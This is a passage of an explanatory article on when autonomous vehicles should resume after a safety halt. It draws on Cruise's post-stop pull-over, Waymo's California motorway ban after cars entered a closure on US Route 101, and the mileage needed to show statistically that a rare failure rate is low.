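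An agent that has stopped should also not rely on the model that caused the halt when it decides whether to resume. The Cruise car's decision to pull over was in effect a decision to resume driving, and the car made it a twentieth of a second after stopping, using the same mistaken model of the scene.

Whether to resume after a repair also depends on whether the repair works outside the cases that prompted it. Waymo resumed motorway rides later in 2026, after its recall. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, and the DMV banned the company from California's motorways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction. Potter adds that the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency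 vehicles and other hazards, which is a much broader test than replaying the known failures.

For rare failures, such proof can't come from driving alone. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in October, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If failures occur at random at a rate of one per $m$ miles, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-n/m}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 30 million miles without a failure. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million in total. The company relied on simulations and old driving records, whose reliability depends on how well they represent today's streets.

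This is a good reason to resume in stages. Cruise first installed its software update in cars with human supervisors, and promised to install it in its driverless cars before they returned to the road. Waymo resumed service the day after the power cut, except in areas that still had no power.
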